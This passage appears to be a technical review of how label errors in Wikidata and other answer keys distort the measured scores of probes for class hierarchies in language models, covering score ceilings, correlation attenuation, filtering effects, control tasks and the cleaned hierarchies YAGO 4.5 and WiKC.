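The second column is the score ceiling, 1 − e. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that no classifier can beat this ceiling on average if the chance of each error depends only on the item's true class and each class's correct label is more common than any single wrong one. They also prove that a classifier whose score approaches the ceiling must also approach perfect accuracy. A flawed key of this kind therefore still ranks the perfect classifier first, but gives it an average score of 1 − e instead of 1.

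The two-option version of the formula appears in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which simulates label errors by flipping labels at random. For a classifier with 89% accuracy and a 10% flip rate, the formula gives an error rate of 18.8% instead of 11%.

Sakata and colleagues ran a control that gave every test item a wrong parent, which allows a rough check of the formula when there are many options. Every label is false, so e = 1 and the formula reduces to (1 − a)/(K − 1). Llama 3.1 8B had an original accuracy of 0.75 and scored 0.007 with wrong parents, which fits the formula if K is about 37. The study's tests offered from a few to a few hundred parents, so 37 is plausible as a typical value, but the check can't be more precise than that.

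Label errors also lower the measured accuracy of good models more than that of bad ones. According to the formula, measured accuracy falls by e × (a − (1 − a)/(K − 1)), which is zero for a model that guesses at random. With 20 parents and a label error rate of 20%, a model with 95% accuracy loses 19 points and a guessing model stays at 5%. The gap between them shrinks from 90 points to 71, so the test understates what the good model has learned.

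In practice, e varies. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten machine-learning test sets. Correcting the errors in two of them, the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10, did not change the ranking of models. *TamilEOT* (2026) calculates a ceiling of 97.1% for a test of whether a telephone speaker has finished talking, based on labels that were 99.3% accurate where two sources agreed and 93.5% accurate elsewhere. These figures come from 197 clips that one listener checked. The best model scored 86.1%, so label errors can explain only a small part of its shortfall.

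*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) reports notable inaccuracies in Wikidata's factual statements and warns that they can penalise correct answers. It instead draws its questions from YAGO, whose constraints remove about 28% of Wikidata's statements. Some relations fail these constraints because they are too sparse, so the 28% is not an error rate.

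### Several correct parents, but only one in the key

A model can also lose points when every statement in the answer key is true. *The Last Jedi*, for example, is both a film and a 3D film. If a researcher randomly keeps one of an item's m correct parents, a perfect model has a 1/m chance of matching it, whichever correct parent the model names. The model would average 50% on items with two parents and 33% on items with three.

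If a share q of the test items have m parents and the rest have one, the maximum score is 1 − q(1 − 1/m). For example, if 30% of items have two parents and the rest have one, a perfect model scores 85%.

Researchers rarely choose the parent at random, however. Nava and Wyart kept the parent that gave each WordNet concept the greatest depth. Under such a rule, the key might always list "3D film" for films like *The Last Jedi*. A model that always answered "film" would then score 0% on these items, but it would score 100% under the opposite rule, where the key always lists "film". So 1/m is only an average over random keys, and a consistent rule can produce any score.

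*LM-CORE* (2022) describes a test of factual knowledge in which the only accepted answer for Michelangelo's profession is "poet", although "painter" and "architect" are also correct. A model that answers "painter" gets no credit.

Sakata and colleagues list the restriction to one parent per item as a limitation of their study, since items in real hierarchies often have more. The restriction probably did little damage to their scores, because they also dropped every item whose listed parent the model failed to choose in a multiple-choice question.

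### No ranking can satisfy a cycle

A depth or generality probe gives each class a single number. Suppose a researcher counts a link as correct if the parent's number is higher than the child's. For the cycle of axiom, first principle and principle, a perfect score would require all of the following:

1. First principle scores higher than axiom.
2. Principle scores higher than first principle.
3. Axiom scores higher than principle.

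The first two imply that principle scores higher than axiom, which contradicts the third. Any method that gives each class one number, whether or not it is linear, can therefore satisfy at most two of the three links in this cycle. The limit is lower with ancestor labels, because each class counts as an ancestor of the other two. That makes six labels, and a ranking can satisfy only three of them.

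The orthogonality equation of Park and colleagues has a similar problem. It requires ℓ_parent · ℓ_child to equal the square of the parent vector's length. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the parent's vector can't be longer than the child's. In a cycle, all the vectors must therefore have the same length, and then the equation holds only if they are identical. A model would have to use one vector for three different concepts to pass.

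In practice, cycles have little effect on test scores. Peng and colleagues counted 35 among about 4.8 million links. If each cycle forces one failure, the score on a test of every link in Wikidata would fall by about 0.0007 percentage points. A random sample of 10,000 links would almost never contain a whole cycle, so cycles would almost never force a failure. The sample might still include the false link from a cycle, which would act like any other false label. Cycles could have a visible effect if a researcher tested a small area that contained one, or used ancestor labels for the classes below a cycle.

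### Errors in depth weaken correlations

Dawes and colleagues score their depth probe partly by how well its predictions correlate with the recorded depths. Errors in the recorded depths reduce this correlation even if the probe is unchanged. Here, a class's true depth is the depth that the researcher's chosen rule would give it in a corrected hierarchy.

If the errors are unrelated to both the true depths and the predictions, they don't change how the predictions and the labels vary together. They only make the labels more spread out, which leads to the standard formula for attenuation:

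observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

reliability = variance of true depth / (variance of true depth + variance of error)

If true depth has a standard deviation of 3 links and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the reliability is 9 / (9 + 4) = 0.69. Its square root is 0.83, so a true correlation of 0.90 would appear as about 0.75. The errors distort the mean squared error more, because they add their variance of 4 to it. A probe with a true mean squared error of 1 would appear to have a mean squared error of 5.

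An error that changes every depth by the same amount does not affect the correlation. For example, two extra classes inserted just below "entity" would raise all depths by two if every route passed through them.

The formula can also show when label errors are unlikely to fully explain a low correlation. The depth probe of Dawes and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.49 on GSM8K. A perfect probe would score that low only if the reliability of the labels were 0.49² = 0.24, which means errors would make up about three quarters of their variance. Labels that bad seem unlikely, although smaller errors could explain part of the shortfall.

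### False parents in the orthogonality test

In Park and colleagues' orthogonality test, the cosine should be 0 for a true parent, but it is about −0.71 for a false one whose vector is perpendicular to the child's and equally long. With both lengths set to 1, the calculation is:

1. The dot product of ℓ_parent with ℓ_child − ℓ_parent is 0 − 1 = −1.
2. The length of ℓ_child − ℓ_parent is √(1 + 1) = 1.41.
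3. The cosine is −1 / (1 × 1.41) = −0.71.

If the parent's vector has length p and the child's has length c, the cosine is −p / √(p² + c²). In the theory, a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular one, so more general classes have shorter vectors. Wikidata's false superclasses are often very general, and a false parent with a vector half as long as the child's would give a cosine of only −0.45.

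A modest number of false parents could still distort the average cosine. If 28% of the pairs had a cosine of −0.71 and the rest had 0, the mean would be about −0.2, roughly what Park and colleagues found for shuffled vectors in their stricter control. Judged by the mean alone, a model with perfect geometry would look no better than one with meaningless vectors. The individual cosines would differ, because most of those from the model with perfect geometry would be exactly 0.

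The calculation works only if the vectors for the child and the false parent come from separate sets of words. In Park and colleagues' method, a false link would add the child's words to the false parent's set, so the two vectors would be partly alike and the cosine could move back towards 0. The figure of −0.71 therefore applies best to a study that takes its parent-child pairs from Wikidata but estimates the vectors from another source.

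Even correct pairs may not give exactly 0. Nava and Wyart argue that word statistics produce this geometry only approximately, so a slightly negative average is weak evidence of either bad labels or a bad model. If orthogonality also appears in arbitrary groupings, as *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* claims, false parents may affect the test result less than the calculation suggests.

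### Eight training examples

False labels can affect the probe's training as well as the test, especially when there are few training examples. Sakata and colleagues estimate each of their linear maps from eight examples. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one of the eight is false is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

| Label error rate | At least one false label in eight | At least two |
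|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 34% | 6% |
| 10% | 57% | 19% |
| 20% | 83% | 50% |

The full method uses 12 maps, with 96 examples in total. At a 10% error rate, the chance that all 96 labels are correct is 0.9⁹⁶, or about 0.004%.

The effect of one false label is harder to estimate. The map averages all eight examples, so each has a weight of one eighth. The concept vector for a parent averages only the examples with that parent, so if there are just two, a false one makes up half of it. Sakata and colleagues did not test this effect. Their data should contain few false labels because of the multiple-choice filter, and they averaged their results over five samples. The risk is greater for a study that trains directly on Wikidata's links.

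False labels can also enter through the prompt. Sakata and colleagues show the model five solved examples before each question, and at a 10% error rate the chance that at least one is wrong is 41%. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) found that accuracy fell by 3.9 points when 30% of the labels in the pool of such examples were wrong at random. Losing the last correct example for an answer lowered accuracy by 10.1 points more than losing the second.

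### Why random errors do less harm in large training sets

A test marks a correct answer wrong when it contradicts a false label. If a fraction e of the test labels are false, a probe that answers every item correctly scores 1 − e, however large the test is. Random errors in the training labels partly cancel out because they pull the probe in different directions, and with enough examples the correct labels outnumber the false ones in every region of the data.

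Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has eight possible inputs and two classes, where each label has a 25% chance of being false. With eight training labels, the classifier can reproduce all of them, including the false ones, and its true accuracy is only 75%. With 32 labels, several for each input, it can't match them all. In their example, the classifier that fits the training labels best matches 75% of them and has a true accuracy of 100%.

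How large a training set must be depends on the probe. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can usually fit any yes-or-no labels, including false ones, for up to 4,097 examples unless the researcher restricts its weights. Dawes and colleagues first reduce the activations to 10 numbers, so their probes should need far fewer examples to learn the correct pattern despite random label errors.

*Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) reports the closest experiment to a distance probe. It learns a linear map so that distances between the mapped points predict labels. With about 10% of the labels wrong in both training and testing, the method scored about 90% against the flawed labels but nearly 99% against the true ones. Training had almost fully recovered from the label errors, but the errors in the test labels still lowered the measured score by about nine points.

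In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) put errors only in the training labels. They trained a language-model classifier on 2,818 short messages, such as support requests, and tested it on 1,065 others. They also trained a simple linear classifier on word and character counts. The last column shows values calculated from the first formula for the language-model classifier, with 2 to 12 possible answers.

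| Random label errors | Measured loss from training errors, language-model classifier | Measured loss from training errors, linear classifier | Calculated loss if the errors were in the test instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 points | 3.1 points | 7–9 points |
| 20% | 3.4 points | 6.9 points | 15–17 points |
| 40% | 8.7 points | 19.5 points | 30–34 points |

Each language-model classifier result comes from a single run, and the loss at 10% could be anything up to about 1.7 points. The linear classifier, which is more like a probe, was clearly more sensitive to errors, though still less sensitive than a test would be.

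In handwriting recognition, *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) also reports that cleaning the evaluation data changed the scores more than cleaning the training data did. It attributes this to the evaluation sets being smaller. But in the formula, the loss depends on the share of test labels that are false, not their number.

### Errors with a common cause

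Systematic errors do more damage than random ones. Khan and Misri also tried replacing 20% of the labels with whichever wrong answer the model was most likely to confuse with the right one. The language-model classifier lost 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for random errors. At a 40% error rate, the linear classifier lost 35.1 points instead of 19.5. They chose the replacements by looking at results on the test items, so the difference may be somewhat exaggerated. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, using a single rival answer for every wrong label lowered the score by 13.2 points more than spreading the errors out.

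Errors from automatic labelling can do more harm than random ones. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) reports that the language model BERT lost only about 10% in accuracy when 70% of its training labels were wrong at random. The loss was up to 35% on a set of Hausa texts, about half of which an automatic method had mislabelled. Wikidata's bulk imports repeat the same mistakes, so their errors are more like those in the Hausa labels than random ones.

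Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) explain why the pattern of label errors matters in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. With ten classes and random errors, an ideal classifier keeps working until 90% of the labels are wrong, because the correct label is still the most common one. If all the errors in a class go to the same wrong class, the limit is 50%. If the errors are concentrated in one region of the data, there may be no safe error rate. In experiments on artificial two-dimensional data, a small neural network lost significant accuracy at error rates of 10–20% when the errors lay far from the true boundaries between classes, where they could create a false boundary.

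A false superclass creates this kind of error. When Wikidata put film under condition, every film had the false label. The activations for films probably lie close together, with no correctly labelled films among them to offset the error. A probe trained to recognise conditions would learn to classify films as conditions, and a researcher who then checked it against correct labels might attribute the probe's mistakes to the model.

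Clustered label errors make a test's score ceiling unpredictable. In a test of 1,000 ancestor labels with an expected error rate of 5%, the actual rate will usually be within about 1.4 points of 5% if the errors are independent. But suppose the items come in 20 groups of 50, such as films or cities, and a single link above each group makes all of its labels true or all of them false. The chance of no false labels is then 36%, and the chance that at least 10% are false is 26%. The ceiling could easily be 100% in one sample and 90% in the next.

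Clustered errors can also fall entirely on one group. A perfect model might then score 100% on 19 groups and 0% on the last, as if it lacked that concept entirely. Random errors with the same average rate would lower every group's score by about 5 percentage points, which would look like slight imprecision. If all eight training examples depend on a single link with a 10% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false label is 10%, compared with 57% if the errors were independent, but when an error occurs, all eight labels are false.

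The first formula is also inaccurate if the model's mistakes tend to fall on mislabelled items, or tend to avoid them. With a true accuracy of 95% and a label error rate of 20%, the formula gives a score of 76%. The actual score is 75% if all the model's mistakes are on correctly labelled items, and 85% if they are all on mislabelled items and match the false labels.

This problem has affected a test in which systems choose the right WordNet meaning for a word in a sentence. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers from several systems against three versions of the answer key.

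| System | Original key | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| ConSeC, an older specialised system | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH, a newer specialised system | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

GPT-5.5 appeared slightly worse than SANDWiCH on the original answer key, but with the same answers it leads by more than ten points on the latest one. If the errors had been random, GPT-5.5's loss of 10.2 points would imply an error rate of about 11%, and ConSeC should have lost about nine points, but it lost three. A system gains from a correction only if its answers match the new label more often than the old one, so the specialised systems' answers must often have matched the false labels or neither version.

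Variants of GPT-5.5 helped choose which items the experts reviewed for the second correction, and this may have favoured GPT-5.5. But leading models from other developers, which had no part in the selection, also gained about three points from that correction.

Systematic errors can affect depth in a similar way. Suppose a test covers two subjects with equal numbers of classes and the same range of true depths. In one subject, a redundant link near the top makes every class appear four links shallower. The errors have a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier example, so a probe with a true correlation of 0.90 would again score about 0.75, but the correlation within each subject would still be 0.90.

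## How can label errors hide a model's real failure?

A flawed answer key can also raise a weak model's score. The test may leave out the items that the model gets wrong, or use a measure that almost any grouping of words would pass. A probe can match some easy labels without finding a hierarchy in the model's representations, and the model gets credit for matching a false label if it or the probe makes the same mistake. Nobody seems to have measured these effects with Wikidata's labels, so most of the figures below are calculations or come from tests with other labels.

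### Filtering by the model's own answers

Sakata and colleagues kept only the items that each model answered correctly in a multiple-choice question, to focus on relations it probably already knew. For Llama 3.1 8B, the filter removed few locations or persons at the lowest level, but more than half of the research topics.

| Subject | Items at the lowest level | Items kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
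| Locations | 27,971 | 25,037 | 90% |
| Persons | 224 | 202 | 90% |
| Organisms | 461 | 389 | 84% |
| Organizations | 235 | 196 | 83% |
| Research topics | 4,464 | 1,959 | 44% |

The probe's accuracy for research topics was 52%, averaged over all levels. If it was also 52% at the lowest level, the probe would find the right parent for about 1,019 of the 1,959 remaining topics. Its accuracy on the 2,505 topics that the filter removed is unknown, so its accuracy on all 4,464 could be anything from 23% to 79%. It is probably nearer the lower end, because the model failed the question about every removed topic.

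The filter also removes items with false labels, since a model that has learned the true parent will usually select it instead of a false label. Suppose 100 of a test's 1,000 items have false labels. Each question has four choices, including the true parent and the label, and the model selects one at random when it hasn't learned the true parent.

| | Model that knows 80% of parents | Model that knows 20% of parents |
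|---|---|---|
| False labels removed | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| True labels removed | 135 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| Items left | 770 | 380 |
| False labels among those left | 0.6% | 5.3% |

After filtering, each model has answered all of its remaining questions correctly. If the probe works equally well on those questions, the two models will get the same score, and only the number of questions left will show that one model knows far less. The filter also removes false labels from the answer key less reliably for the weaker model. If the true parent is missing from the choices, even a good model may pick the false label, and more false labels will remain.

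Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the study, kept only 1,302 research topics (29%), the fewest of the four models, yet it had the highest average accuracy over the five subjects. The different selection of items doesn't fully explain this, because on the items that all four models had answered correctly, its accuracy for research topics was still 69%, compared with 53% for Llama 3.1 8B. But that comparison leaves out every item that the smaller model got wrong.

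A high score after filtering is therefore good evidence that a linear map can recover an item's parent from a model's activations when the model can output that parent. The score doesn't measure how much of the hierarchy the model has learned.

### Geometry that fits any grouping

A weak model can also pass a test whose measure doesn't depend on meaning. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues make this objection to Park and colleagues' orthogonality test, which checks whether the difference between a child's vector and its parent's is perpendicular to the parent's. They applied the original code to a list of emotions and to five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each, and the resulting plots looked much like those for animals. Untrained, random unembeddings produced the same geometry.

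They explain this partly by the whitening step, which pushes the vectors for different words towards being perpendicular. A worked example in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* has six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are all perpendicular and have length 1. An invented class "blegg" contains a, b and c, and its subclass "lant" contains only a. The classes mean nothing, but they pass the test if each class's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors:

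1. The blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3. Its dot product with itself is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3.
2. The lant vector is a. Its dot product with the blegg vector is also 1/3.
3. The dot product of blegg with lant minus blegg is therefore 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

(The post uses the sum of the vectors instead of the average. That gives 1 − 3 = −2, so the example as written fails the test.)

The result depends on the parent's set including the child's words. Park and colleagues derive the same result for random vectors, using a "child" set of dog, sandwich and running and a "parent" set that adds France, scientist and diamond. High dimensionality alone would not produce it, because unrelated vectors of equal length give a cosine of about −0.71 in this test, not 0.

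A false link in Wikidata adds the child class's words to the parent class's set. With the data from May 2026, the set for "condition" would include words for films, so the vectors for film and condition could pass the test because of the false link.

Real words cluster by meaning, so a false link won't always pass. Suppose that each vector is an average, that the film words and the other words under "condition" form two unrelated clusters, and that the averages of the two clusters have the same length. The cosine then depends on how many of the parent's words come from the child:

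| Share of the parent's words that come from the child | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.71 |
| 10% | −0.62 |
| 25% | −0.45 |
| 50% | 0 |

A false link is therefore easiest to miss when the misplaced class is large compared with the rest of its false parent. If the class contains more than half of the parent's words, the cosine becomes positive. These values are only a rough guide, because Park and colleagues don't use a simple average, although they describe their method as similar to one.

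### The reply from Park

Park replied in a comment to an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. He accepts that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and points to a revised paper that adds them. He also objects that the critics plotted joy and sadness without estimating a vector for joy. When Park estimated one from the critics' word lists, the cosine between sadness and the difference "sadness minus joy" was 0.68. Reversing the difference to match the parent-child test makes the cosine −0.68, close to the −0.71 expected for unrelated vectors. The emotions therefore did not pass the test, and this part of the critique is weaker than the plot suggested.

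The main new baseline, the shuffled control with separate 70% word samples, gave cosines of around −0.2. This is clearly different from the cosine between random vectors in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions, which is typically within about 0.02 of zero. But vectors with no meaning would be expected to give about the same result under this sampling method. Separate 70% samples of random vectors give a cosine of about −0.24 if half of the parent's words come from the child, and about −0.16 if a quarter do.

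The critics acknowledged in the comments that these shuffling controls were much better, but they were still concerned about using the vectors to steer a model. The revised paper also reports that the pattern disappears without whitening. This fits the critics' explanation, but it also fits Park and colleagues' theory, which requires the whitened space.

The stricter baseline makes it less likely that overlapping sets explain the result for WordNet. But it would not reliably reveal a false link in Wikidata, because separate samples still share many words. With random vectors, a false link would move the cosine only to about −0.2, compared with −0.71 for sets with no words in common.

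### Labels that need no hierarchy

Some labels are true but make weak tests. For example, Wikidata makes human a subclass of person, and the two classes have nearly the same members. A model could treat the words as synonyms and still get this link right. In their WordNet data, Park and colleagues merged each parent that had only one child with that child, which removes some pairs like this. The same rule would not remove the human and person pair if person had another subclass.

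Very broad ancestors cause a similar problem. The majority-class baseline is the score from giving the most common answer every time. Suppose a test asks four questions about each of 1,000 items (the shares are invented):

| Does the item fall under this class? | Share of "yes" labels | Score for always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 100% | 100% |
| Concrete object | 90% | 90% |
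| Person | 50% | 50% |
| Writer | 10% | 90% |
| Average | | 82.5% |

A probe that scores 90% on this test has closed only 43% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

Tests of direct parents can also have a high baseline, even with thousands of possible parents. Wikidata has so many scholarly articles that a probe always answering "scholarly article" would be right about 38% of the time on a random sample of its entities from 2023.

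False superclasses can make labels easier to predict. If a test based on the May 2026 data covered only whether films are conditions, a probe that always output "yes" would score 100%. A researcher might conclude that the model represents films as conditions, even though the probe could get that score without using the model's activations.

A class's name can also reveal its parent class. "Terrestrial planet" contains "planet", and in the data from Sakata and colleagues, "automotive company" and "media company" both fall under "company". A probe could match such labels by detecting the repeated word. This might help explain why organizations had the highest accuracy of the five subjects, though Sakata and colleagues did not test it.

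One check is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models explain people's behaviour, uses a classifier based on word counts, with more weight on rarer words, to measure how much information the wording already provides. For a hierarchy, the same kind of classifier could be trained to predict each parent from the child's name. If it did as well as the probe, the probe's score would be poor evidence of anything beyond shared words.

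### Shared ancestors in training and test

A probe should face new items in the test, but items that are new can still share classes with the training data. The simplest case is a class that appears in both sets. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) describes a "probe" that learns nothing from the activations. It looks up the label that a word had in training, and gives the most common label if the word is new. If every word always has the same label, its accuracy is:

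accuracy = 1 − (share of test examples with new words) × (share of labels that are not the most common one)

Suppose a researcher records the activations for each class name in several sentences, and 80% of the test examples use names from the training data. If 60% of the labels are "yes", a lookup table that stores the training labels and answers "yes" for new names scores about 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%. Ravichander and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when both words were new, which suggests that this kind of memorization is a practical risk.

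*Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models* (2021) puts each WordNet concept, with all its synonyms, in only one of the training, validation and test sets. It also tries to use each concept equally often as the broader and the narrower term. Without these precautions, a probe could learn that "animal" is usually the broader term and answer correctly without comparing it with the other word.

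Testing a probe on new items does not expose a label error if those items share a false ancestor with the training items. Suppose the hierarchy wrongly classes films as conditions. A researcher trains a probe for "condition" on 800 films and 800 unrelated items that are not conditions, then tests it on 200 more of each. A probe that learns to recognise films will score 100%, because the training and test labels contain the same error. Against correct labels, it would get every film wrong and score 50%. The model may have no useful representation of conditions, but the researcher could not tell this from the original test.

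Sakata and colleagues reduce this risk by splitting each hierarchy just below its root. For locations, they train on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and test on Asia and Africa, so a training city and a test city share only the root as an ancestor.

The same split is difficult in Wikidata because a class can belong to several branches. A researcher who trained on "abstract entity" and tested on "concrete object" in 2024 would have found tens of thousands of classes that belonged to both. The researcher could drop these classes or assign each to one side, but false links higher in the hierarchy could still give the two sides the same false ancestor.

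### Models that repeat Wikidata's mistakes

A model might also agree with a false label because it has learned the same error. Wikidata's data is in the public domain, so anyone can republish it, and some of that text could end up in a model's training data. This is a conjecture, as there seems to be no study of whether models learn false class links this way.

If a model learns Wikidata's errors from its training text, this probably affects direct parents more than distant ancestors. A copy of the database would include the link from video work to video recording, but it wouldn't state that *Casablanca* is a condition, because that follows only from a chain of links. To learn that, a model would have to combine the links itself or be trained on text that already states the conclusion.

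The effect on the score is easy to calculate. If e is the share of false labels, a is the accuracy on correctly labelled items, and m is how often the answer matches a false label, then:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + me

Suppose 10% of the labels are false (e = 0.1), and a model matches 80% of the correct labels (a = 0.8) and 90% of the false ones (m = 0.9). Its score is 0.72 + 0.09 = 81%. Against a corrected key, the answers that matched false labels would be wrong, and the score could be at most 73%.

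A system's answers sometimes match errors in the answer key. SANDWiCH's score on a word-sense test fell when Philippov and colleagues rescored the test with labels corrected by experts, so some of its answers must have matched incorrect labels. The drop doesn't show where those answers came from, and the test didn't use Wikidata.

### What control tasks can detect

Researchers often check a probe by training it on random labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the standard version, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Its *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*.

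They tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, on ELMo, an early language model. There were 45 possible labels.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network did slightly better on the real task, but it also memorised nearly all the random labels. Even the linear probe memorised most of them, so using a linear probe doesn't rule out memorisation. Comparing ELMo's first and second layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

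Later studies found limits to the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. This accuracy therefore depends on the model's activations as well as on how much the probe can memorise.

Random labels are also uninformative when the training and test words are completely different, because memorising the training words doesn't help with new ones (*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, 2026). *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) shows how this can distort selectivity. On some tasks with separate training and test sets, the control probe did worse than predicting the average, so its score was negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. But for depth in a sentence's grammatical tree, selectivity was negative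 throughout training, meaning the control probe did better than the real one.

For their shuffled-parent control, Sakata and colleagues shuffled only the test labels. They kept the maps and concept vectors they had fitted to correct pairs, so the control doesn't measure how well the method could learn a false hierarchy.

More structured shuffles can separate broad knowledge from detailed knowledge. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two of them to test probes that predict success or failure from different positions in a model's reasoning. One gives each position a single random label, so a probe can succeed by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels within each position, so a probe can learn only how often each position leads to success. All 50 main probes beat the control with shuffled labels.

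A researcher could adapt this to a hierarchy by shuffling the country labels among cities in the same region. Suppose there are 50 countries, in ten regions of five, each with the same number of cities. A model that encodes only a city's region and picks a country at random within it will be right 20% of the time, ten times the 2% expected from picking among all 50. The model may therefore seem to encode something about countries. But it would also score about 20% on the shuffled labels, which shows that it encodes only the region.

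The original kind of control task, with a random label for each class name, detects only some of the problems in this section:

| Why a weak model can pass | Does the control detect it? |
|---|---|
| The filter removed its failures | No. The control uses the same remaining items. |
| The geometry fits any grouping | Not directly, because the orthogonality test has no trained labels to replace. It needs shuffled vectors with the same overlaps between word sets. |
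| One answer covers most items | Yes, if the random labels are as unevenly distributed as the real ones. |
| Names share words with their parents | No. Random labels remove the connection between the name and the answer. |
| The same classes appear in training and test | Yes. The probe can memorise their random labels too. |
| Training and test items share a false ancestor | No. The probe can learn the false group more easily than random labels, so its selectivity may be high. |
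| The model has learned Wikidata's errors | No. Its activations contain the false information, so selectivity may again be high. |

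## How can a study separate label errors from model failures?

A researcher needs labels more reliable than Wikidata's own to tell whether a low score comes from the model or from errors in Wikidata's labels. Three projects have published cleaned versions of Wikidata's class hierarchy, which are easy to use but have gaps and probably errors of their own. Having people check a sample of labels takes longer, but it gives a direct estimate of the error rate and can reveal when false labels have raised a score.

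### YAGO 4.5: people choose the upper classes

Suchanek and colleagues built YAGO 4.5 by putting a small, hand-made hierarchy on top of Wikidata's lower classes:

1. They took general classes such as person, event and organization from Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages. After dropping those they couldn't use and adding a few of their own, they had 41 upper classes.
2. They matched most of these by hand to one or more Wikidata classes. They left a few very general ones, such as place, unmatched, so that items could enter only through approved subclasses.
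3. A program imported everything below each matched class. It rejected 57 links that would have closed a cycle, about 40,000 redundant links, and about 9,000 links that would have put a class under two top-level classes declared disjoint.
4. They removed 1.3 million classes without instances, as well as whole subject areas such as scholarly articles.

This left 133,000 classes, compared with 2.8 million in Wikidata in April 2023. It also removed many false superclasses, because the program imports nothing above a matched class. For example, the chain from city up to mathematical object is broken if city or a class just above it has a match.

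False links lower in the hierarchy are more likely to survive. The disjointness rule, as described, rejects whichever conflicting link the program reaches second, which may be the correct one. If the program had already put a kind of activist under organization by mistake, it would reject the correct link to person. A false link within a single branch, such as one kind of event wrongly placed under another, breaks no rule.

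Suchanek and colleagues used a reasoning program to confirm that YAGO 4.5 contains no logical contradictions, but a hierarchy without contradictions can still contain false links. They also tested whether YAGO 4.5's classes help a system decide which entity a name refers to, such as which Paris. Average accuracy was 58%, compared with 52% for the previous version, YAGO 4, which had only about 10,000 classes. The test therefore shows the value of having more classes, but not whether they are more accurate than Wikidata's.

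The YAGO project says that version 4.6, released in July 2026, includes files of the Wikidata statements that the project excluded. A researcher could check a test's labels against these files to find class links that YAGO rejected.

### WiKC: one language model checks each link

WiKC is the cleaned hierarchy that Peng and colleagues made from the March 2024 dump. After they had extracted the classes and dropped those without a description or instances, only about 40,000 remained. They then gave Mixtral 8x7B the names and descriptions of the two classes in each link, and asked whether the first was a subclass of the second, a superclass, equivalent, irrelevant or none of these. Its answers determined most of the changes:

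1. Cut links that Mixtral classified as irrelevant or none.
2. If Mixtral reversed a link, cut it when the lower class had another parent, and otherwise merge the two classes.
3. Remove redundant links.
4. Merge classes that Mixtral classified as equivalent or that had the same name.
5. Check whether a merged class should also inherit the other parents of the class it absorbed. Mixtral approved 118 of 280 such links.
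6. Remove rare or uninformative classes, including most of those without a Wikipedia page.

WiKC has about 17,000 classes and 20,000 links. More than 99% of the missing classes were removed before Mixtral checked any links, so WiKC's small size is weak evidence of how many errors Mixtral found.

In the first step, the program cuts a link only if the lower class can still reach "entity" another way, or if the cut would detach no more than three classes. If a false link is the only route from a branch of 200 classes to "entity", the link stays, and so do all the false ancestors it creates.

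Merging classes can introduce new errors. Mixtral classified tweezers as equivalent to forceps, so WiKC treats everything under tweezers as forceps. A probe that distinguishes the two would get a lower score for doing so.

Peng and colleagues also found mistakes in Mixtral's answers. For the link from coke plant to coke, the answer included an invented class, "coke plant's product". In another case, Mixtral's explanation correctly described an input device as a type of physical interface, but its answer reversed the relation.

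### How accurate is WiKC?

Peng and colleagues also used Mixtral to judge the result, so the comparison with Wikidata isn't independent. The table shows the share of class statements that Mixtral classified as true, grouped by the class's shortest distance from "entity".

| Depth of the class | Wikidata | WiKC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 41% | 67% | 26 points |
| 5–9 | 47% | 76% | 29 points |
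| 10 or more | 37% | 75% | 38 points |
| Overall | 43% | 70% | 27 points |

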